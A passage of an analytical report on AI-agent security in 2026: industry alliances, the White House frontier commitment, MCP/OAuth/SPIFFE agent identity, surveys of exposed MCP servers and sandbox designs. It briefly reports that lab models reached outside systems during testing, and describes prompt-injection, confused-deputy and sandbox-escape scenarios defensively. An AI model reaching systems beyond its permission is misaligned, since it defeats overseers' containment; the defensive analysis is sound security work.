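This exchange is closer to SAFE's purpose than anything else the labs do together. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the forum and the alliance, so they could in principle carry lessons between the two, but confidentiality would probably stop them from passing on the most useful details unless the two groups agreed on terms for sharing.

### What OpenAI has published itself

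OpenAI published four documents on security between April and October 2026, and they differ considerably in how demanding they are. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, is an action plan for giving more defenders access to AI. In late August, shortly after publishing its findings on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI released an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*.

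More than 120 organisations signed the letter. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI*, they agree that current security practice will soon be inadequate, that AI can help vulnerable organisations protect themselves, and that organisations must respond together. They urge every organisation to fix its known weaknesses, verify the repairs and give people and systems no more access than they need. They want governments to help hospitals and water utilities obtain AI defences, and frontier AI companies to provide access, training and support to under-resourced operators of critical infrastructure.

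The letter's advice on limiting access applies to agents as much as to employees, but it includes no rule for how to do it, so a company could sign without changing any of its agents. The signatories include Anthropic and Google, as well as at least eleven members of the alliance: Amazon's cloud business, Capital One, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Okta, Red Hat, Uber and Visa. NVIDIA did not sign, although its competitors AMD and Cerebras did.

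In September, OpenAI issued initial guidelines for training frontier models. *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (Gibson, 2026) describes two parts, one technical and one operational. The technical safeguards are alignment training to keep a model from attempting harmful actions, containment in case it tries anyway, and monitoring to catch it before it does damage. Under the operational part, staff should have a chance to raise objections in advance, someone should be accountable for each approval, and the lab should be able to pause a run or return to an earlier version of the model.

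These guidelines address the kind of failure that led to the July break-in. They would do little for the shop, which never trains a model but has to worry about its agent's access to the payment service. The shop also wouldn't have to change its software if another lab contained its models differently. But different training practices could leave one lab's models more dangerous than another's, so disagreement between labs about these practices could weaken security without making any products incompatible.

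OpenAI's October blueprint comes closer to the shop's situation, because it assigns duties to developers, inference providers (companies that run models for others), deployers and users. The developer of a closed model often runs it too, whereas with an open-weight model, one company may release the weights, another may run them and the shop may deploy the agent. Dividing duties by role can cover both arrangements if the other companies accept the duties OpenAI has assigned them. OpenAI cannot impose those duties on a company that only downloads someone else's model.

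### The commitment at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a two-page document called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here just means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The chief executive signed for each company except OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, signed instead.

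The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees repairs

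Only the first layer deals directly with agent security. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes it as requiring companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ...". OpenAI would have failed this requirement in July, as would Anthropic and Meta, which had also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing.

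The clause specifies the result and leaves the method to each company. It does not mention sandboxes, approvals or credentials. A lab could try to comply by cutting its test environment off from the internet or by allowing some connections and monitoring them closely. It could also adopt the SAFE draft's suggestions on network access. The commitment and the alliance's draft are therefore compatible, largely because the commitment is so general.

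The external audit could matter more, since outsiders can rarely check a lab's claims about its own controls. But none of the four layers specifies a standard for the auditor to apply. One candidate is the framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several prominent AI companies (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). If Anthropic's auditor used that framework and Meta's used another, both companies could pass and their customers would not know which had the better controls.

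The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the general wording may become more specific. NVIDIA could bring the alliance's drafts to those meetings. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

Trump called the document "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center was more critical of the whole approach, arguing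 that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Pascal is probably right that a promise without penalties will not restrain a company when keeping it becomes expensive. The commitment could still be useful because the companies have publicly promised an external audit, so a customer or journalist can now ask each of them who carried it out and what the auditor found.

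### Money for open-source security

The labs also pay for security work on software they do not own. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These seven funders belong to five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google DeepMind is part of Google. Two existing projects manage the money: Alpha-Omega, which funds audits and security staff, and the Open Source Security Foundation.

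The grants respond to a problem that AI has made worse. Automated tools now find flaws in open-source software faster than its volunteer maintainers can sort and repair them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, warned that grants alone would not solve the problem, but thought the Open Source Security Foundation had the resources to help overworked maintainers process the reports.

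Alpha-Omega had awarded a little over $20 million in its four years, so the new grants are large for this field, though small for the companies paying them. It is hard to argue that the labs oppose open-source security in general, since all three were funding it months before the alliance existed. But the grants don't commit the labs to any rule for agents, and a lab can pay to repair a widely used open-source library while keeping its own model and the details of its safeguards private.

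### Twelve companies on six lists

The table compares twelve companies that develop models, supply infrastructure or play a leading role in these groups. The lists date from different years. The CoSAI column shows only founding sponsors, and the Agentic AI Foundation column shows only the top tier of founding members, so a company marked "no" in either column may still have joined. Cisco and IBM, for example, joined the Agentic AI Foundation at a lower tier.

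| Company | CoSAI, founding sponsor (July 2024) | Frontier Model Forum (end of 2024) | Agentic AI Foundation, top tier (December 2025) | OpenAI's letter (August 2026) | Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Open Secure AI Alliance (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
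| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cisco | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| IBM | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hugging Face | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

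Eight of CoSAI's fourteen founding sponsors appear to have joined the alliance: Amazon, Cisco, Cohere, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Wiz. Google itself isn't listed, but it agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz, a security company. That link doesn't commit Google to anything, but it gives Google's security staff an easy way to follow the alliance's work.

### Rival groups or a division of labour

The lists do not divide the companies along consistent lines, which suggests that two rival groups are not forming. Any two columns of the table have at least two companies in common. Amazon and Microsoft appear in every column except the Joint Commitment. NVIDIA, which founded the alliance, also joined the three labs in founding CoSAI and signing the Joint Commitment. Of the five companies that led the drafting of SAFE, all except NVIDIA signed OpenAI's letter a few weeks later.

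Even so, there is some evidence of rivalry. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear in every column except the alliance's, and NVIDIA launched the alliance although it was already one of CoSAI's main sponsors. NVIDIA then did not sign OpenAI's letter. Perhaps each company prefers the projects it leads, and they are competing for influence more than disagreeing about security. Neither absence has a public explanation, so this is a guess.

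Judging by the table, the same companies divide the work among several bodies. CoSAI writes guidance, the Agentic AI Foundation looks after a protocol, the Frontier Model Forum lets developers exchange sensitive knowledge, and the alliance mostly builds tools. A company such as Microsoft has a reason to take part in all four because it develops models, sells access to other companies' models and has to secure the agents its customers run.

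However, the groups' roles overlap. CoSAI set out to create a scorecard to help developers report security problems to others, the forum shares threat information, and SAFE would collect incidents. The companies behind the Joint Commitment plan to write best practices too. In September, NVIDIA added another venue, its Open Agent Safety Platform, which chief executive Jensen Huang presented as a way for industry, researchers and governments to share practices and agree on evaluations.

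The table probably also exaggerates the overlap, because most of the twelve companies are very large and can send people to every group. The alliance has about 120 members, many of them smaller firms with no seat in the Frontier Model Forum and little time for CoSAI's meetings. A small maker of agent software might read the alliance's rules and none of the other groups'.

### What a shared membership can show

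When two companies belong to the same body, their engineers have a place to meet and some shared legal terms for working together. That makes disputes, such as one about a token format, easier to settle than between companies with no contact. Funding a body for several years also suggests that a company expects to get something from it.

Two companies can belong to the same group and still disagree on rules. Anthropic and NVIDIA both helped found CoSAI, and two years later they publicly disagreed about whether open weights favour defenders. Google and OpenAI sided with NVIDIA on open weights but did not join its alliance. Large companies can also disagree internally. The people who attend CoSAI's meetings may have no say over the default settings of their company's coding agent, and those settings do more to protect the shop than the company's sponsorship does.

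A company's absence from the alliance is just as hard to interpret, since it can adopt or ignore the controls in the SAFE draft whether or not it is a member. To find out whether companies agree, one has to compare the rules their products enforce.

Companies that belong to both groups have a reason to prevent a conflict. Suppose the alliance required one format for an agent's identity and the Agentic AI Foundation's projects required another. Microsoft would have to support and test both formats and explain the difference to its customers, so it would have good reason to object while the rules were still drafts. Cohere, which belongs to the alliance but has a much smaller staff, might choose just one.

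## Do the rules for agent identity and credentials conflict?

The main rules for agent identity and credentials fit together fairly well because they do different jobs. SPIFFE, an open-source framework that some members of the Open Secure AI Alliance work on, lets a program prove its identity. OAuth, the standard behind the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets a program use part of someone's account without holding that person's password. Engineers from companies inside and outside the alliance are writing the specifications that connect the two, but these are unfinished. Many of the MCP servers researchers have found on the internet also require no credentials.

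### Which program, for whom, and with what permission

When the online shop's agent requests a refund, the payment service needs to check which software is calling, for whom it acts and what it may do. Confirming one of these doesn't confirm the others. The caller might be the shop's agent but be working for a temporary assistant who has no authority over refunds. It might be working for the owner, who can do anything with the account, but have permission only to read past payments. Or it might be a thief's program with a copy of the agent's token.

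SPIFFE identifies which software is calling. OAuth deals mainly with which user the software is acting for and what it is allowed to do. An OAuth access token is a credential that a program attaches to its requests. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how one token can record the agent, the user and the permitted actions in separate fields. The token also names the service that should accept it. However, the token only records the agent's identity, so the server that issues it needs another way to check which program is requesting it.

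MCP applies OAuth to tools. Its authorization rules cover how an agent finds where to get a token and what the tool must check before accepting one. The tool's owner still decides what each permission allows, such as whether the "refund" permission covers a refund of $10,000.

### How an agent gets a token under MCP

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the current rules, dated 28 July 2026. They are part of the protocol's fifth version in under two years. The first version required no authentication for remote servers. Authorization is still optional, but a remote server that supports it should follow these rules.

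An MCP server is the program through which a service offers its tools, and an MCP client is the part of the harness that connects to it. An authorization server, which the tool's owner or another company may run, issues the tokens. The user logs in and gives approval there, so the agent never needs the password. If the shop's agent had never used the payment service before, the exchange would go like this:

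1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and replies with the address of a document about itself.
2. The client reads that document to learn which authorization server issues tokens for this tool. It then reads the authorization server's own description to learn where to send requests and which features it supports.
3. The client identifies itself, preferably with a web address that hosts a description of the client. It can also use an ID that the two sides arranged earlier or, with older servers, register on the spot.
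4. The client invents a one-time secret and opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. Its request includes a scrambled version of the secret, the permissions it wants and the address of the tool.
5. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server sends a short-lived code back through the browser.
6. The client checks that the code came from the authorization server it meant to use, then trades the code and the original secret for an access token.
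7. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this tool.

The one-time secret protects the code in step 5, because a thief who intercepts the code can't redeem it without the secret. The tool's address in step 4 protects the token. It is a request for the authorization server to issue a token that works only at the payment service, so a malicious calendar tool that obtained the token could not use it there or anywhere else that checks tokens properly.

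This protection depends on both the authorization server and the MCP server. Clients must always send the tool's address, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that the token is bound to one service only if the authorization server supports the feature. The MCP server must therefore check that the token was issued for it.

The check in step 6 is the main way the July version tightens the rules, according to *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026). It stops an attacker who controls one authorization server from tricking the client into handing over a code from another. Clients must now perform the check whenever the authorization server supplies its name. If an older server neither supplies its name nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check, so the attack remains possible. The July version also deprecates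 registering on the spot, keeping it only for older authorization servers. Model Context Protocol (2025) had already ranked it below the web-hosted description.

An agent can start with few permissions. If the shop's agent has permission only to read payments and tries to issue a refund, the MCP server should refuse and specify the permission required. The client can then ask the user for a new token that includes that permission.

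Some of the rules allow products to be compatible but poorly secured. For instance, authorization servers "should" issue short-lived tokens, but the rules set no maximum lifetime. One vendor's tokens could last five minutes and another's a week, and both would work with every client. A stolen token would be much more useful to an attacker if it lasted a week.

Tools that run on the user's computer are outside this exchange. An MCP server that a harness starts locally should take its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings that the computer passes to the program. Ambient authority tends to arise there because other programs on the machine, including the agent's own commands, may be able to read the same settings. A harness can keep the tool's environment separate from the agent's, but the authorization rules don't specify how.

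### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. MCP servers are exposed to this because they often stand between an agent and another service.

Under MCP, a server must reject tokens meant for other services and must never pass on a token it received. Suppose the payment service's MCP server has to ask a bank about the customer's original payment. It must get a separate token for the bank, as a client in its own right. Forwarding the agent's token would be easiest, but the bank would have to accept a token issued for the payment service. Any other tool that obtained such a token could also use it at the bank, and the bank's records would show the agent as the caller when the request came from the tool.

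A subtler version involves an MCP server that acts as a proxy for an outside service and uses one fixed client ID there for all users. An employee approves the proxy once, and the outside service stores her approval. An attacker then registers a new client with the proxy and sends her a link. If she opens it, the outside service receives the same ID and may skip the approval page, and the authorization code can end up with the attacker. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires the proxy to ask the user to approve each newly registered client before it contacts the outside service.

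These rules protect an agent's tokens from other programs, but an attacker can still trick the agent into misusing them. If malicious instructions in an email cause the shop's agent to refund a thief, the payment service receives a valid token from the expected agent with permission to make refunds. Dissanayaka writes that OAuth can establish that a grant is valid but not that the agent "should have wanted it".

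### How SPIFFE identifies a program

Programs traditionally prove their identity with a password or key, which they have to store somewhere safe. Unlocking that store usually takes another secret, which also has to be stored safely, and so on. HPE describes the SPIFFE specification as an attempt to end this chain of secrets. SPIRE is software that implements SPIFFE.

SPIRE avoids the regress by checking the running program, so nobody has to give the program a password first. It can check which machine the program runs on and what the platform reports about the program, and compare these facts with rules that an administrator has set. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived document that the program can use to prove its name. Ping Identity gives the example name `spiffe://bxcompany.internal/agents/planner`. The first part is the trust domain, usually one organisation or part of one, and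 the rest identifies the program within it.

When it joined the alliance, HPE (2026) listed SPIFFE and SPIRE among the open-source projects it already contributed to. It did not present them as an alliance standard, so other members are not obliged to use them. The approach also extends beyond the alliance. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho (2026) describe an industry shift towards using the credentials of the platform a program runs on, so that developers do not have to manage secrets themselves.

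A SPIFFE name doesn't identify the person behind a request. If 200 employees use the same agent, all their requests can carry the same name. The name also stays valid when a prompt injection takes over the agent, because the program is still running on the expected machine. SPIFFE makes it harder for a stranger to impersonate the shop's agent, but it can't replace OAuth's record of the user and the permissions.

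SPIFFE also does not depend on whether the model is open or closed. It identifies the program that runs the agent's loop, and the model can be a separate service that this program calls. So a company could switch its agent from GLM to Claude and keep the same SPIFFE name.

### The work to connect them

Several groups are now writing rules for using SPIFFE and OAuth together. The broadest effort is a draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta, Ping Identity, Zscaler and Defakto Security. They wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic standards. By September 2026, an IETF working group on program identity had adopted it as the basis for its own draft. Kasselman and colleagues warn that many teams are reinventing existing mechanisms in isolation, which could produce incompatible systems, so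 they show how to combine those mechanisms and propose no new protocol.

Some of their rules are stricter than MCP's. They say the model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make it use or reveal them. Anthropic's test with an employee's cloud keys shows why. They also reject fixed API keys as agent identity, because such keys usually last a long time and work for anyone who copies them. They want an agent to prove its identity when it requests a token, whereas MCP also accepts clients that can't do this, such as a desktop app that has no safe place to keep a secret.

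The stricter and looser rules can coexist. An agent that can prove its identity can use an authorization server that doesn't require proof, but a server that requires it will reject a desktop app that has none. The stricter server would be safer but would have fewer customers, which may tempt some operators to adopt the looser rule.

*OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann and colleagues, 2026) fills in one of the missing connections by letting a program present its SPIFFE document to an authorization server in place of a password. The server checks the document's signature, its expiry date and whether it was meant for that server alone, then checks that the SPIFFE name belongs to a client it knows. In the draft's example, the document expires after five minutes. The draft also adds a field for the SPIFFE name to the web-hosted client description that MCP prefers,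 so the two specifications are converging on that point.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for logging in across websites, supplies other parts. Kasselman and colleagues use one of its protocols to send an approval request to a user's phone while the agent waits. They use another to tell services that an account has been disabled or a session revoked. If an employee leaves the company during her agent's long task, the tools it uses could then cut off its access without waiting for the token to expire.

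Most of the IETF documents are still drafts, so a company that builds on them now may have to change its software later. Notes from the July 2026 IETF meeting show that the working group was still handling detailed comments on its format for program credentials, which it hoped to finish before its next meeting. The March version of the SPIFFE draft contained an unresolved note about how servers should advertise one of its methods.

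### One payment, from SPIFFE to OAuth

Suppose the shop has grown into a company with its own servers. Maria, an accountant there, asks the company's agent to pay the invoices due on Friday. The agent has a SPIFFE identity, but the invoicing tool belongs to another company and accepts only OAuth tokens.

One way to connect them is Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension that Model Context Protocol lists as stable. With it, the employer's identity provider, the system staff use to log in to their work accounts, makes the decision. If the extension were combined with the SPIFFE draft, the exchange would run as follows.

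| Step | What happens | What is standardised | What needs a private arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SPIRE checks the running agent and gives it a short-lived identity document | The SPIFFE name and document formats | The company's rules for which program gets which name |
| 2 | Maria logs in, and the identity provider gives the agent a signed statement of who she is | OpenID's login standard | The agent's registration with the identity provider |
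| 3 | The agent contacts the tool without a token and learns which authorization server to use | MCP's discovery rules | Nothing beyond the tool's address |
| 4 | The agent proves its SPIFFE identity to the identity provider and presents Maria's statement | The SPIFFE proof, in draft | The identity provider's trust in the company's SPIFFE domain |
| 5 | The identity provider checks company policy and issues a signed grant for the tool's authorization server | The MCP extension | An administrator's decision that Maria's group may use the tool |
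| 6 | The agent trades the grant for an access token | The MCP extension | The tool's trust in the identity provider, a match between Maria and an account, and a way for the tool's side to recognise the agent |
| 7 | The agent calls the tool, which checks the token and its permissions | MCP's token rules | The meaning of each permission, such as any limit on payments |

Setting up the private arrangements takes most of the work. The SPIFFE draft leaves it to the two organisations to establish trust and register the agent before the first request. For steps 5 and 6, Atlassian explains that the requesting application and the tool must trust the same identity provider. If the invoicing company doesn't trust the provider Maria's employer uses, the exchange stops. Maria could approve access in a browser under MCP's ordinary rules, but that wouldn't help with a job that starts overnight.

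The products also have to support the same options. Okta was the first identity provider to work with the extension, and Anthropic has built it into Claude. The Model Context Protocol project has set up a group to collect compatibility problems, because the extension is useful only if the identity provider, the client and the tool's authorization server all work together. Adding SPIFFE makes the combination more experimental. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a similar link between SPIFFE and OAuth token exchange, but the technologies covered on that blog are still under development and not part of supported products unless a post states otherwise.

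### Where Maria's consent can disappear

The company could leave Maria out of the record from the start by having the agent request a token on its own behalf. OAuth also allows this, and it requires only the agent's SPIFFE identity, so the company could skip steps 2 and 5. The payments would go through, and the tool's log would show that the agent made them, but not that Maria asked for them or whether she had the authority to. A compatibility test wouldn't catch this because it follows the standards.

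Even in the full exchange, Maria never approves the tool herself. An administrator approves it for a whole group, and the identity provider keeps a central record of its decisions. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP, describes the extension as a way to eliminate consent screens in the browser. Group approval seems reasonable for a company's own invoices, and it spares employees a long series of approval pages they might stop reading. But the record then shows only that accountants may use the tool, so it can't confirm that a particular accountant wanted a particular payment.

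The token also doesn't contain her actual request. "Pay the invoices due on Friday" has to be translated into a permission such as "pay invoices", and Kasselman and colleagues leave that translation out of their draft's scope. If the agent misreads a date and pays an invoice due next month, the token still covers that payment. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth captures consent only once, when the user grants access, although the agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards.

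The company could have the agent ask Maria before each large payment. But if she clicks "approve" in the harness, the invoicing tool may never receive her approval. Kasselman and colleagues argue that such a click is not authorization by itself, and that the agent should turn it into a grant from the authorization server, for instance through the request to her phone. They admit that the phone protocol doesn't suit mid-task approvals very well, so this part needs more design work. Until then, even a sensible approval step in a harness can leave no evidence that another company can check.

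The last danger comes after step 7, when the tool contacts Maria's bank. MCP forbids the tool to forward her token but doesn't require the replacement to identify her. If the tool uses its own account at the bank, the bank sees only the tool. OAuth has a token exchange procedure that can pass her identity to the bank, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend it. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a request to add explicit support for this procedure to MCP was still open in May 2026, and companies were improvising their own solutions.

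An investigator might therefore have to piece together Maria's part from the records of the harness, the identity provider, the tool and the bank. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit systems often record isolated events and don't consistently show who delegated what or what the user intended. Their draft would link those records. That would also help an incident-reporting scheme such as SAFE, which can't recover an approval that nobody recorded.

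### What deployed servers actually do

The largest survey of live servers is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two databases of internet-connected systems, and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP session, and 7,973 replied correctly. They checked 100 of these manually and found one mistake.

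Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% used fixed tokens or API keys. A fixed key can be enough for one person's private tool, but it doesn't give a service with many users a standard way to ask each of them for consent.

Many of the open servers probably expose little of value. Most of those in a random selection the researchers looked at were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses and phone numbers. The percentages are also based on network addresses, not organisations, so a company with many addresses could be counted many times. When the researchers examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they set aside 387 as duplicates.

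The same study found at least one security flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers it tested. All of them let new clients register on the spot, and the researchers could reach and log in to them. The researchers had to leave out another 316 because of strict company access controls, and those may well be better protected. The most common flaws were in client registration and affected 96.6% of the 119. Some servers, for example, let anyone anonymously register a client with any return address. An attacker could then send a user a convincing approval link and receive the resulting code. MCP now discourages on-the-spot registration, which should reduce the problem as operators upgrade.

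*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of tested servers lacked OAuth, a much more alarming figure. Padilla gathered candidate servers from eleven sources, including software registries and lists of website certificates, and scanned them four times between 15 and 24 July 2026. He found 640 live servers and tested 414 of them in depth. The tests excluded servers that answered with an authentication error, so the sample leans towards unprotected ones. The 91.8% also includes servers that used fixed keys. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (about 23%) let anyone use their tools without credentials.

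Padilla found fewer servers using OAuth than Zhou and colleagues did, but also a smaller share with no protection. The exact numbers evidently depend on how researchers find servers and what they count. The population also changes quickly. Three days later, 193 of those 464 servers were gone. It is still fairly safe to conclude that most MCP servers visible on the internet don't use OAuth and that a sizeable minority, perhaps between a quarter and two-fifths, have no protection.

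Both studies collected their data before MCP's July rules came out, so neither measures how well operators follow them. The studies also don't cover servers inside company networks, such as the ones Maria's employer would run for its own staff.

### The gaps do not follow the open/closed line

Neither study recorded which models used the servers, so they cannot show whether agents with open-weight models are more or less safe than agents with closed ones. There is little reason to expect a difference, because both send an MCP server the same kind of request, and both can reach a server that its operator leaves open.

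The people writing the rules don't divide along that line either. OpenAI is outside the alliance, but one of its employees is writing the IETF draft with staff from Amazon and Okta, which are members. Anthropic, also outside, adopted the MCP extension together with Okta and Microsoft. The SPIFFE draft has authors from IBM, an alliance member, and from NIST. Individual engineers are writing these drafts, and their employers could still choose different products, but a lab that wanted a separate system of agent identity would be unlikely to help write a shared one.

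Who runs the agent matters more than whether its model is open. The shop can give a SPIFFE identity to an agent on its own servers even if that agent calls a closed model over the internet. If a lab hosts the whole agent, the shop's SPIRE software has no access to the machine and can't check the program, so the shop has to trust whatever identity the lab provides. Someone who rents a hosted agent with an open-weight model would have the same problem, but closed models are more likely to come as part of a hosted agent, so this could look like a split between open and closed systems.

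Resources also matter, because a large company has an identity provider and administrators who can set up the private arrangements in Maria's case, while a three-person shop may have neither. Copying an API key into a settings file is also quicker than any of the exchanges above.

A real incompatibility could still develop if alliance members began to require SPIFFE proof from every agent while the labs' hosted agents identified themselves only by web address. The members' tools would then reject those agents until someone built a bridge. HPE's announcement contains no such requirement, and the drafts that connect SPIFFE with OAuth would supply most of the bridge.

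For now, the larger weakness is the gap between the specifications and what people deploy. Open and closed agents already share Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), and its authorization rules have improved with almost every version. But a server can implement none of these rules and still work with every MCP client, as thousands of servers without authentication do.

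## Do the rules for sandboxes and permissions conflict?

The rules for sandboxes and permissions rarely conflict, because each company applies them inside its own systems and doesn't have to match anyone else's. NVIDIA, Anthropic and OpenAI agree on the most important rule, that an agent in a sandbox should reach only approved network addresses. Their products differ in how much of the agent the sandbox covers, who may grant exceptions and what happens if the sandbox fails to start. A company could therefore copy a policy from one product to another and unknowingly weaken its protection.

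### Five places to confine an agent

Suppose the online shop's agent runs the tests for the checkout code, and an attacker has hidden a script among them that tries to send the customer list to an outside server. The shop could try to stop the script in the harness or the operating system, or with a container, a virtual machine or separate hardware.

A harness checks the agent's request before anything runs. Anthropic says that Claude Code's permission rules check a command's text, and that in one mode a second model also checks whether the command is safe. A request to run the tests looks harmless, so the harness would probably allow it. Once the test script is running, these checks can't restrict what it does.

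The same limit applies to NOOA, the research harness NVIDIA contributed to the Open Secure AI Alliance. NOOA inspects model-written code before running it and refuses to load certain software modules. NVIDIA warns that these checks are "not a containment boundary" and tells users to run NOOA inside a sandbox such as OpenShell, because the generated code could delete files or send private data elsewhere. Both are open security tools from NVIDIA, but only OpenShell is meant to contain an agent.

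Operating-system rules apply to a program while it runs, and to every program it starts. On a Mac, Claude Code and Codex both use the built-in system Seatbelt. On Linux, both use the tool bubblewrap, while OpenShell restricts access to files with Landlock, a feature of the kernel (the core of the operating system). Such rules would stop the hidden script from contacting a server that nobody had allowed, however harmless the original command looked. But they cover only the programs someone has placed under them, and a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape them.

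A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, so it can hold the whole agent, including its harness. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel. A program that breaks out of one gains access to that kernel, as Superuser explains, and an attacker can then reach other programs running on the same cluster of machines. Software called gVisor reduces this risk. According to AWS Labs, it intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and serves only a restricted set.

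Docker runs each agent in a small virtual machine, which has its own kernel and, according to Docker's *Security model*, shares no memory or processes with the host. But Docker's *Default security posture* states that the agent edits the user's real project folder by default and can change any file in it, including build scripts and Git hooks, which are programs that the version-control tool Git runs automatically. If an employee later builds the project outside the virtual machine, a script the agent has changed will run with her access. Claude Code and Codex use a lighter kind of sandbox, yet both block changes to Git hooks, so stronger isolation doesn't protect better in every respect.

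NVIDIA's Sentry, announced in September 2026, runs on BlueField-4, a processor separate from the one running the agent. Gibson relays NVIDIA's claims that Sentry inspects an agent's requests and the responses to them, and stops the agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary. Because Sentry has its own processor, an attacker who took over the main operating system would still not control it. A shop with three laptops is unlikely to own such hardware, so Sentry is mainly for data centres.

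None of these layers reliably prevents a wrong refund, so the shop still needs an approval rule. Approval rules vary more between products than sandboxes do.

### Four designs compared

NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe the default settings of OpenShell and Codex, and Anthropic publishes a similar guide for Claude Code. *Agent Sandbox* describes a vendor-neutral project from Kubernetes, the open-source system that many companies use to run containers. The project provides a standard way to create, pause and delete isolated environments for agents.

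| Design | Default network access | Default file access | Who approves exceptions | What enforces the rules | Is the code open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | None until a policy lists the destination and the program | Can read system folders and write to the working folder and `/tmp`; most other files are out of reach | An operator | The Linux kernel and a proxy outside the sandbox | Yes |
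| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | None until someone allows a domain | Can read most of the computer; can write to the working folder and a temporary one | The user or a second model | macOS or Linux and a proxy, for shell commands only | The sandbox is, the harness is not |
| Codex on a user's computer | None | Can write to the project and temporary folders, or nowhere in read-only mode | The user or a reviewer model | macOS, Linux or Windows | Yes |
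| Kubernetes Agent Sandbox | Sets none | Sets none | Has no approval step of its own | Isolation software the administrator chooses, such as gVisor | Yes |

All three products with a network default block all traffic. Tools built on the Kubernetes design can add the same rule. For example, kagent's *Agent Sandbox* describes a sandbox that denies all outbound traffic except to listed domains and limits writing to the working folder and `/tmp`. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly recommends that developers use virtual machines and an approved list of destinations. These examples show no sign of a split between open and closed ecosystems in sandbox design.

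Companies rarely keep an allowlist empty, because agents need to download software and reach their tools. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime blocks unauthorized agent network connections during development by default?* mentions that the policy shipped with OpenShell's community image already allows connections for Claude Code, package installation and Git. Data could leak through any allowed site, and Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let an agent leak data through it. Two companies that start with the same default could therefore have very different protection after a month of adding exceptions.

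The tools differ more in what they confine than in their defaults. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. It then confines shell commands, but not Claude Code's own file tools or the MCP servers that Claude Code starts on the user's computer. Codex's permission profiles similarly don't cover MCP servers or app connectors, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. OpenShell sandboxes the whole agent. For similar coverage in Claude Code, Anthropic recommends running the entire program inside a container or Anthropic's open-source sandbox package, but users have to set that up themselves.

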